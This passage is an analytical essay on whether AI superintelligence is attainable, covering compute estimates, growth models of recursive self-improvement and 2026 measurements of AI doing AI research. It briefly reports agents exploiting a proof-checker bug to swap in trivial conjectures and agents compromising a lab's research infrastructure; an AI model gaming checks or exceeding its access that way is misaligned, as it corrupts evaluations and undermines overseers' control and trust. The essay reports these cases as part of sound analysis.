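Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by 10¹⁵ gives 7 million, but for all we know the brain is much closer to its physical limit than that and makes quite good use of its 20 watts. An arithmetic operation consists of many simpler logical steps and may erase a great many bits. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, the ratio would fall to 700, and with Carlsmith's higher figure of 10¹⁷ it would fall to 7. The 10¹⁵ is also an estimate of what a computer would need, not a count of anything the brain does.

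The physical case is strongest on power, because a machine can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre, the scale at which companies now plan AI infrastructure, uses as much power as 50 million brains. Its chips are less efficient than brains, however. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on about 700 watts. That matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain but takes 35 times the power. A gigawatt would run about 1.4 million of these chips, ignoring cooling and other equipment. They would match about 1.4 million brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, and more or fewer on other estimates.

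| Operations a second to match one brain | Brains matched by 1.4 million chips |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 140 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 14,000 |

Chips are also still far from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, an old blog post, estimated that graphics chips used about a billionth of a joule per operation, so 10¹⁵ operations a second would take a megawatt. The H100 needs less than a thousandth of that power for the same number of operations, partly because its arithmetic is less precise. Each operation still uses over 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, chips could become about 20,000 times more efficient before they reached the limit.

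Signals can also travel faster in machines than in brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and optical fibre carries them at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 2 million times as fast. A nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. In that time a signal in optical fibre covers 300 kilometres. A machine 300 kilometres wide could therefore pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does, apart from delays in its switches.

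By these numbers, a machine can do far more computing than a brain, but it would not necessarily be more intelligent. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and that a real machine also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance.

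The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points each time its computing power grows by some fixed factor improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Weather forecasts have no such scale, and there is no agreed one for intelligence. The survey does support the claim that more computing kept helping in all five fields, though each further gain took much more of it. Computing also has to be combined with a good method. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, even chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly.

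### What software can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that a program with exactly the abilities of one human expert would have simply because it was software. These advantages would grow as computers improved.

- **Speed.** Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. More or faster chips can speed up a program's reasoning too, whereas nobody can make neurons signal a thousand times faster.
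- **Memory.** A program can hold much more in mind at once than a person can, and store a large part of the internet.
- **Exact copying.** A copy includes everything the original has learned. A hospital that needs a second surgeon has to wait for someone to complete many years of training, but a company that needs a second copy of a program has only to find a computer for it.
- **Shared experience.** Copies can pool records of what they have done, and even the adjustments that learning makes to their internal connections. A thousand copies could each spend a day on a different kind of case, and all of them could then have a thousand days' experience.
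- **Change of hardware.** A program can move to a better computer, stop for a year and resume, or start again from a backup.

Some of these advantages are still partly theoretical. The language models of 2026 mostly stop learning when their training ends, so a thousand copies at work do not automatically learn anything lasting from one another. A system can also learn less from a record of another system's decisions than from acting itself, because the record does not always show what would have happened if the other system had acted differently.

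Software may have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues accept that analogue hardware, which represents quantities directly instead of as digits, could in principle use less energy. They also report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to reduce the world to a few powerful concepts because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. In his view, a machine that can exchange vast amounts of raw data has less need for such concepts and might never learn to form them. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up our concepts, though whether that is enough remains open.

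Speed and memory increase how much thinking a system does without necessarily improving its quality. Vinge's objection about the fast-thinking dog applies if the system starts below some important threshold. It is weaker against a program at the level of a human expert, since experts solve new problems when they have more time. There is still a limit to what fast thinking can achieve. Chalmers's one-second Manhattan Project would require compressing five years of thinking into a second, a speed-up of about 160 million times, which is much more than the difference in speed between nerves and optical fibre. The actual project also had to build factories, purify uranium and test a bomb, and faster thinking by the designers would not speed up that physical work.

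### Many copies as one superintelligence

Copying could produce superintelligence without any single system surpassing people. In the fixed-year test that Genewein and colleagues propose, 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years of work. A collective of 30,000 expert-level copies, each thinking at ten times human speed, would do the same amount in one year, which is about what the test allows. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the gigawatt data centre has enough computing power for 1.4 million years of human thought a year, more than four times as much. If AI software became as efficient as that estimate assumes, there would be enough hardware for such a collective.

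Groups of AIs might organise much as companies and universities do, with specialists, managers or markets, and they could communicate much faster. The head of a large human organisation can't talk to everyone, so information passes through layers of managers who shorten and distort it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, which would make many of those layers unnecessary.

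Equalling the experts' hours does not mean equalling their results, and coordination can fail in several ways.

Work may be hard to divide. If a project takes one worker 100 days, and 10 of those days go to steps that must be done in order, a million copies of that worker would still need at least 10 days. Faster copies could shorten the thinking in those steps, but not physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture.

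Communication also takes more effort as a group grows. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 10,000 workers form about 50 million. Fast connections can carry the messages, but every copy still has to work out which ones matter.

Exact copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of 101 systems has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they all get the same questions wrong, the vote is right 60% of the time, no better than a single system. Human groups get much of their strength from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far copies of one model can develop such differences, perhaps by starting with different instructions. They observe that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, and that the gains come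 mostly from working in parallel.

Mistakes can spread as well. If one copy finds a bad argument persuasive, the others probably will too, and a single faulty or hostile member could mislead the whole group.

Adding more minds helps least with tasks at which one brilliant person beats a committee. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had strong young players to advise them. Kasparov won a hard game. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat the best individual at such tasks, so a crowd of average minds might never qualify. A collective of human-level copies would probably surpass human organisations first on problems that split into many parts and have answers that are easy to check. Surpassing them at virtually everything would require either better individual systems or solving these problems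 of organisation.

### How far expertise could go

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, draws on psychology to ask what makes people good at things and whether a machine could have more of those qualities. He cites Bostrom on the possibility of a rapid leap in intelligence, but his evidence comes from research on firefighters, forecasters, chess players and gifted children, and does not depend on Bostrom.

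Sotala adopts the theory that experts have better mental representations than novices. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to look for and what to do, while a novice has to reason it out and often gets it wrong. In an unfamiliar situation, the expert runs a mental simulation, for example by imagining where to attach a rescue harness and what it would do to the person inside it. On this view, expertise consists of recognising patterns and simulating what will happen, and Sotala considers how far a machine could improve on each.

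The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory can't hold more. One economist predicted fairly well how Poland would fare after communism by thinking through inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert colleagues considered only inflation and unemployment, and didn't simulate anything. Computer models can already include thousands of variables, so a machine that built such models for itself, and corrected them when they failed, might predict much better than any person.

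Sotala cites "superforecasters", the most accurate members of a large forecasting tournament, to show that better prediction is possible. The tournament scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, and always saying 50% would score 0.5. In the first year superforecasters scored 0.25 and other participants 0.37, the scores someone would get by always giving the right answer a probability of about 65% and 57% respectively. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Even the best ordinary methods of prediction therefore leave room for improvement.

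The same evidence raises a problem for the idea that bigger simulations are the way to get better forecasts. Sotala notes that superforecasters had many questions to answer and only a few hours a day, so they probably did not consider far more factors than their rivals. He infers that considering slightly more factors can bring a large gain. It is equally possible that the number of factors mattered little and superforecasters were better at choosing and weighing them. In that case, a machine that could handle 10,000 variables would gain little from them until it had the same judgment.

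Pattern recognition depends on feedback. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become real experts because they soon find out whether they were right. Clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers often don't find out, and long experience makes them little better. More intelligence can't find a pattern where there is none, and some events may be too chaotic for anyone to predict. But whether a field is predictable also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theories and instruments. Simple statistical programs can already judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly better than their friends can.

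A machine might also get feedback faster. Chess players improve mainly by studying published games, guessing each move and then checking what the grandmaster played. Sotala suggests that an AI system could learn about people in a similar way, from the huge number of conversations recorded online. This would teach it to predict what people say to each other. Predicting how someone would respond to a new argument from the machine itself is harder, because the records contain no examples of such responses.

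Sotala's best argument that human ability is not the limit is that biological constraints stopped brains from evolving further. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head. Brains use a lot of energy, nerves are slow, the components are unreliable, and a larger brain has to devote a larger share of its volume to wiring. These constraints are unrelated to how much intelligence is useful, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level where they stopped human brains.

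Extra intelligence seems to keep bringing benefits as far as we can observe. In a study of more than 5,000 Americans in the top 1% of ability, about 20% of the lowest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 32% of the highest quarter and 1% of the general population. For patents, the figures were 3.8%, 7.5% and 1%, and 19% in a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level. Better schools and more encouragement for the most gifted may explain part of the difference. The study also covers only humans, so the benefits could still fall off sharply just above the human range. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns at some point but says nobody knows where. The biological limits give us no reason to put that point at the human level, and we can't use them to work out how far above it the point lies.

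## Growth in computing power and AI that improves AI

Machines far above the human level are physically possible, but people can build them only if they can obtain the necessary money, chips and methods. The argument that superintelligence is attainable rests largely on the rapid growth in computing power and the efficiency of AI algorithms over the past decade. Those who expect it to arrive quickly also argue that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up.

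### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A method that needs half as much computation for the same result is as good as twice as many chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

- **Hardware:** a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, a trend that has lasted six decades.
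- **Spending:** investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
- **Algorithms:** the computation needed for a given result has fallen to about a third each year.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

Better hardware and algorithms also make existing abilities cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If a company ever built one system with an expert's abilities, at almost any price, it could probably afford thousands of copies several years later. A superintelligence made of many copies therefore looks attainable, provided that someone solves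 the problems of organising them. The trend doesn't show that the first expert-level system can be built. Ability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each equal gain in ability might require a tenfold increase in effective compute.

Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. A budget that grows 2.5 times a year is about 9,500 times larger after a decade, so a company that spent $10 billion this year would have to spend about $95 trillion in ten years, which is most of what the world economy now produces in a year. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take if some of the factors stopped growing.

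| What keeps growing | Growth a year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 2.9 years |
| spending and algorithms | 7.5 times | 3.4 years |
| hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| algorithms only | 3 times | 6.3 years |

Progress in algorithms is the hardest factor to measure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts models that took different tests on a single scale, then separates the gains due to more training computation from those due to better software. It concludes that each year developers need about one-sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability.

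*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay on a website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates catch-up progress at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. A user of the forum LessWrong objects that this result depends heavily on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, so that later models could easily match them with far less. The objection seems right, and the higher figures probably reflect how quickly others catch up with an inefficient first model more than how quickly the best methods improve.

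On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain from algorithms accounts for 45% of the 11-fold total, and Epoch AI's sixfold gain would account for 58% of a 22-fold total. The factors also depend on one another, because researchers need computing power to test new methods as well as to train finished models. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress in algorithms too.

### Whether chips can keep improving

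Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that hardware has little room left to improve. In Dettmers's account, graphics chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and later improvements came from changes that engineers can make only once or a few times, such as lowering numerical precision. A chip that represents numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 can do roughly twice as many operations, and using 4 bits doubles the number of operations again, but this can't continue for long because a number needs at least one bit. Dettmers expected scaling to become physically impractical after one or two more years.

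Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that developers were wasting much of the hardware they already had. Some leading open models had used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical capacity in training. New models also lag behind new hardware, because developers train them on chips they bought a year or more earlier. Developers therefore have room to improve, but the gains from making better use of existing chips will also run out.

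Even if Dettmers is right about chips, he may be wrong about AGI. If hardware stopped improving but the other trends continued, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 3.4 years instead of 2.9. His argument holds only if spending and algorithms stall as well, and there was no sign of that in the months after the essay. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the scale that combines benchmarks has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024. It rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, almost exactly on trend. However, six months is a short test of a forecast about one or two years.

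### The argument for an explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument shows only that the machine could improve on human designs. The improvements might be small, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve every time, or each might take longer than the one before.

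Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff with being the first to discuss hyperbolic growth in AI that improves itself, in 1985. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. If researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, they will work twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling will then take one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series will be over in four years.

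In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter separates this explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If every mind in a simulated society ran a million times faster, its members would notice nothing unusual, because everyone around them would have sped up too. People outside would see the society do a million years of thinking in one year, even if none of its members had become cleverer. Vinge similarly distinguishes a mind that is only faster from one that is better.

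AI systems can contribute to recursive improvement by rewriting their own code, or by producing proofs, tools and worked solutions that the next model learns from, much as people learn from textbooks. Genewein and colleagues add a third route, in which groups of agents divide up their work, become more efficient, and use the resources they save to support more agents.

### A growth model

Economists who study research use a simple model that makes the argument easier to test. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is

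R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so R grows with A. If R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β), which rises as A grows if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

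| λ − β | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 years | an infinite number by year 7.7 |
| 0 | as long as the last | 10 years | one a year |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 20 years | slower and slower |

The factor 0.87 is 2^(−0.2), and the total of 7.7 years is 1 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)). No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out would end the growth before 7.7 years had passed.

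The sign of λ − β decides whether there is an explosion, but it matters less over the first thousandfold improvement. If the first doubling takes a year, that improvement takes 6 years with an explosion and 20 with slowing growth. The length of the first doubling matters about as much. If it were four months, even the case with slowing growth would reach a thousandfold improvement in under seven years. Progress could therefore be fast without an explosion, or slow for years at the start of one.

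Bostrom's equation for takeoff has a similar structure, but this model comes from the economics of innovation, and its exponents can be estimated from the history of research.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives five reasons to doubt a strong version of the intelligence explosion claim, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

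- **Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** Many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026.
- **Good ideas become harder to find.** Research resembles fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first.
- **A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.** Mining materials, building factories and generating power all take time, and one step that engineers can't speed up holds back the rest.
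- **Physical constraints close off routes.** Transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, dense circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** If so, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing.

The population example shows that extrapolating a growth curve is risky, but not when growth in AI will slow. Population growth slowed partly because parents chose to have fewer children, and software may not face a similar slowdown. Physical constraints also limit software less than chips, since better algorithms don't require new factories.

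In the growth model, β represents declining research productivity. Thorstad's evidence includes drug development, where US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. For computer chips, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, only by using far more labour and capital.

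The chip figures are less discouraging than they sound. Steady growth with falling productivity means that research effort rose about 18-fold while transistor numbers doubled roughly 21 times, a gain of about 3 million. In the model, this gives

β / λ = ln 18 / ln 3,000,000 ≈ 0.19

so λ is about five times β. Chips did become harder to improve, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated if better chips had supplied research effort in proportion. They did not, because people did the research. The calculation doesn't show that software behaves in the same way, and drug research may be a much worse case. It does show that "ideas get harder to find" is no answer to the explosion argument until someone says how much harder.

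Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this ratio, λ/β, for software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded from the record of past research that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which requires a ratio above 1. However, the range of uncertainty also includes values below 1. The estimates come from periods when the number of human researchers and their computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress.

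Thorstad anticipates this objection, arguing that productivity falls because of the problem itself, so AI researchers will face the decline too. That is true, but there could soon be far more of them. Genewein and colleagues point out that with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. The semiconductor industry took four decades to achieve a similar increase.

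### Experiments as the bottleneck

Artificial researchers still have to run experiments, and most AI experiments need chips. If a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a week, a million artificial researchers could not run more than that, though they could choose the experiments more carefully and learn more from each.

Whether an explosion is possible without new chips therefore depends on how well thought can replace computation. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each needs the other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated which description fits, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, thought and computation were substitutes, which would allow an explosion through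 software alone. When they accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models, the two were complements, which would all but rule out such an explosion. Ten years of data from four companies are not enough to decide between these results.

Some methods show their value only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times in large systems, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Some other improvements that depend on scale bring little benefit in small experiments or even make results worse. A researcher who could run only small tests might therefore discard a method as valuable as the transformer. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its competitive V3 model with 2.8 million hours of chip time, although export controls had restricted its access to the best chips.

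Forecasters can also assume the bottleneck from the start. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, which rules out an explosion in software alone. The model is useful for studying what would happen if companies stopped buying chips, but it can't be evidence against a software-only explosion because it assumes there won't be one.

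OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that computing power is scarce even for a leading company. Security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra cut the computing allocated to experiments with models of its class by 59% in a week. Researchers' increased use of other models offset about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). They evidently had other experiments to run but had lacked the computing power.

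Information may limit self-improvement even when computation doesn't. A system's predictions depend on its initial assumptions, the data it has seen and how well it reasons from them. Rewriting its own code can improve the reasoning but adds no data, so a system that only modified itself would eventually learn all it could from its data. It would then need new observations, and collecting them can take time that better reasoning wouldn't reduce. This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become all-powerful without outside contact, but a weaker one against self-improvement at AI companies, whose systems can run experiments and talk to millions of users. It also doesn't establish how much present systems could still learn from the data they have.

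### Seven frictions and the replies to them

Genewein and colleagues collect the main obstacles between AGI and superintelligence and pair each with something that might overcome it.

| Obstacle | How it would slow progress | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | models grow faster than the supply of new human writing | simulations, practice against other agents and the models' own best work can supply more |
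| Money and resources | investment, energy and chip supplies can't keep multiplying | AI products earn money for expansion, and research reduces what each system needs |
| Limits of neural networks | today's approach may never reach AGI | researchers keep extending it, and may replace it with AI's help |
| Harder research | each discovery takes more effort | companies can add artificial researchers much faster than human ones |
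| The abstraction barrier | systems trained on human concepts may not form new ones | many copies could still outperform human organisations, and systems could learn from the world directly |
| Evaluation | nobody has a quick test of general ability above the human level | AI can help to write and mark tests, or work on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery |
| Deliberate slowdown | accidents, harm or public anger may lead governments to cap progress | economic and military competition pushes the other way |

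The obstacles are linked. A model's own output is useful as training data only if something can separate the good from the bad, so the reply to the data obstacle depends on solving the problem of evaluation. Separating them is easiest in areas such as chess, where a machine can check its own answers.

Even automatic checking can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and eventually organised a boycott. Recursive improvement that relied on that checker would have rewarded cheating and counted it as progress.

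Unlike the other obstacles, a slowdown could be deliberate, and this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that companies agree on limits to how well a model may predict text after its first stage of training, and go no further until they can monitor such models properly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but notes that this measure does not cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

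### AI doing AI research in 2026

Full recursive improvement means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says "we are not there yet". Companies now publish figures on their progress, using several kinds of measure, each with its own weakness.

Activity is the easiest thing to count. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every working day of its research staff. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average in October was 5.7 days per researcher. A day that an agent spends on a useless idea raises this figure as much as a day that produces a discovery.

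OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports success rates for tasks that researchers gave to AI agents. From March to October, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated in those months, so some of the improvement may have come from giving agents more suitable work. Success also varied by type of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for running models.

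Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The measurement is not independent, because Claude supplied some of the ratings used to calculate it.

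Writing more code does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor. Anthropic reported about an eightfold increase in code, but Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why research may have sped up much less. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time, and every project also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase would then have to include a lot of code of little value, such as tests of ideas that nobody would have bothered with when coding took longer.

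AI agents still seem weak at choosing ideas. An agent that can score its results can try many methods and keep what works, but nobody can score a proposal this way before trying it. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a tiny share of what its agents wrote, and that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

In interviews that The Rundown AI summarises, OpenAI's staff complained about agents' research judgment and credited humans with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. A company can also get by with poor judgment if it has enough chips to test many bad ideas, so the supply of chips would again limit progress.

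### Whether progress has sped up

The explosion argument concerns the pace of improvement, which METR placed staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4.

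METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. In answer to a hypothetical question, 101 OpenAI staff said how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that was a fair exchange, the remaining 60% could do the whole team's work with the agents, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. Both numbers are rough guesses, and their agreement may be a coincidence.

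The evidence for METR's conclusion is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing AI research. AI did very little of that research in April 2024, yet the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to grow almost twice as fast that month, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a new emphasis on training by trial and error.

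Some readers of METR's assessment expect an intelligence explosion soon. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But bottlenecks often appear only once research has sped up enough to reach them. Chips for experiments, for example, may become scarcer as agents propose more experiments, and OpenAI itself expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

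If λ > β, progress would compound as Cotra assumes, but one measured increase can't establish that this is happening. A rise to 1.9 times the old pace fits a process that keeps accelerating, but it also fits one that speeds up once, when agents become useful, and then continues at the new rate. Repeated measurements over the next few years could distinguish the two. Even a single speedup would matter for attainability, because at twice the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about three years instead of six, without an intelligence explosion or new chips.

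## Arguments that superintelligence is impossible or ill-defined

People who argue about how fast AI will improve mostly assume that a level above human intelligence exists. Some critics deny this, arguing that ranking minds makes no sense, or that mathematics and logic rule out a machine with human abilities, let alone greater ones. Despite their titles, several of these arguments bear more on whether superintelligence is attainable or would come quickly than on whether it is possible.

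### Whether one mind can be above another

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Kelly thinks minds differ in many ways, as pieces of music do in melody, tempo, instruments and loudness, while people tend to picture intelligence as loudness alone, which can always go up. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but we don't conclude that squirrels are smarter than us.

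Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but one mind can still surpass another on all of them. Suppose we score three minds on memory, reasoning and persuasion. The first gets 9, 2 and 3, the second gets 4, 8 and 5, and the third gets 10, 9 and 9. Whether the first is more intelligent than the second depends on how much we care about memory, but the third is more intelligent than both, however we weigh the scores. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine likewise compares the machine with people one activity at a time. Kelly's point does make superintelligence harder to reach, because a system has to surpass people at nearly everything. It is also a good reason not to call a system "smarter than us" when it is better than us at some things and worse at others.

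François Chollet made a related claim in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", two years before he defined intelligence as efficient learning. He wrote that general intelligence does not exist, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it "not a promising sign" to use this theorem as evidence about the limits of AI. The theorem does not support Chollet's claim or Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialised systems, because the problems we meet have patterns.

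The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how one method can be more general than another in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Imagine three ways of predicting the tosses of a coin that may be bent:

- A fixed program always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others.
- A learning program uses Laplace's rule. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). It starts at 50%, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 66.5%. Within a few hundred tosses it does nearly as well as the fixed program on that program's own coin, and it also does well on every other bent coin.
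- A person can learn the same things and can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which the learning program would treat as a fair coin.

None of the three does well on every conceivable sequence. But the learning program does well on more of the sequences we are likely to meet than the fixed program does, and the person does well on more still. So "more general" has a meaning, even though nothing is completely general.

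Kelly's more serious objection, if correct, is that engineers can never optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will be worse than specialists at each task. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. If minds face the same trade-off, a superintelligence may be impossible even though each of its abilities is possible separately.

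The comparison with physical machines is flawed because a crane can't turn into a lathe, but one computer can run a chess program, a translator and a proof checker. A general system can call on whichever of these it needs. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed. A brain has 20 watts to divide among its abilities, whereas a company that wants a machine to be better at both law and chemistry can give it more chips.

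The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly and to Erik Hoel, who had expanded Kelly's argument. Hoel compares mental abilities to sliders, where pushing up attention might pull down memory. The post attributes many human trade-offs to biology. Human nerve cells, for example, could not be much smaller without starting to fire at random. Some savants have an extraordinary ability and function well otherwise, which would be hard to explain if every gain in one ability required a loss elsewhere. A machine might also be able to reset its sliders for each task, while a person whose excellent memory interferes with creativity cannot turn it down. The post makes a plausible case that the human balance is not the best possible, although nobody knows what trade-offs a very capable machine would face.

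Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity have one, and he asks why we couldn't already be at it. He seems right that there is a limit, but superintelligence doesn't have to be infinite, and the limit could be far above us. Sotala's point about the biological constraints on human brains is a reason to think the limit is that high.

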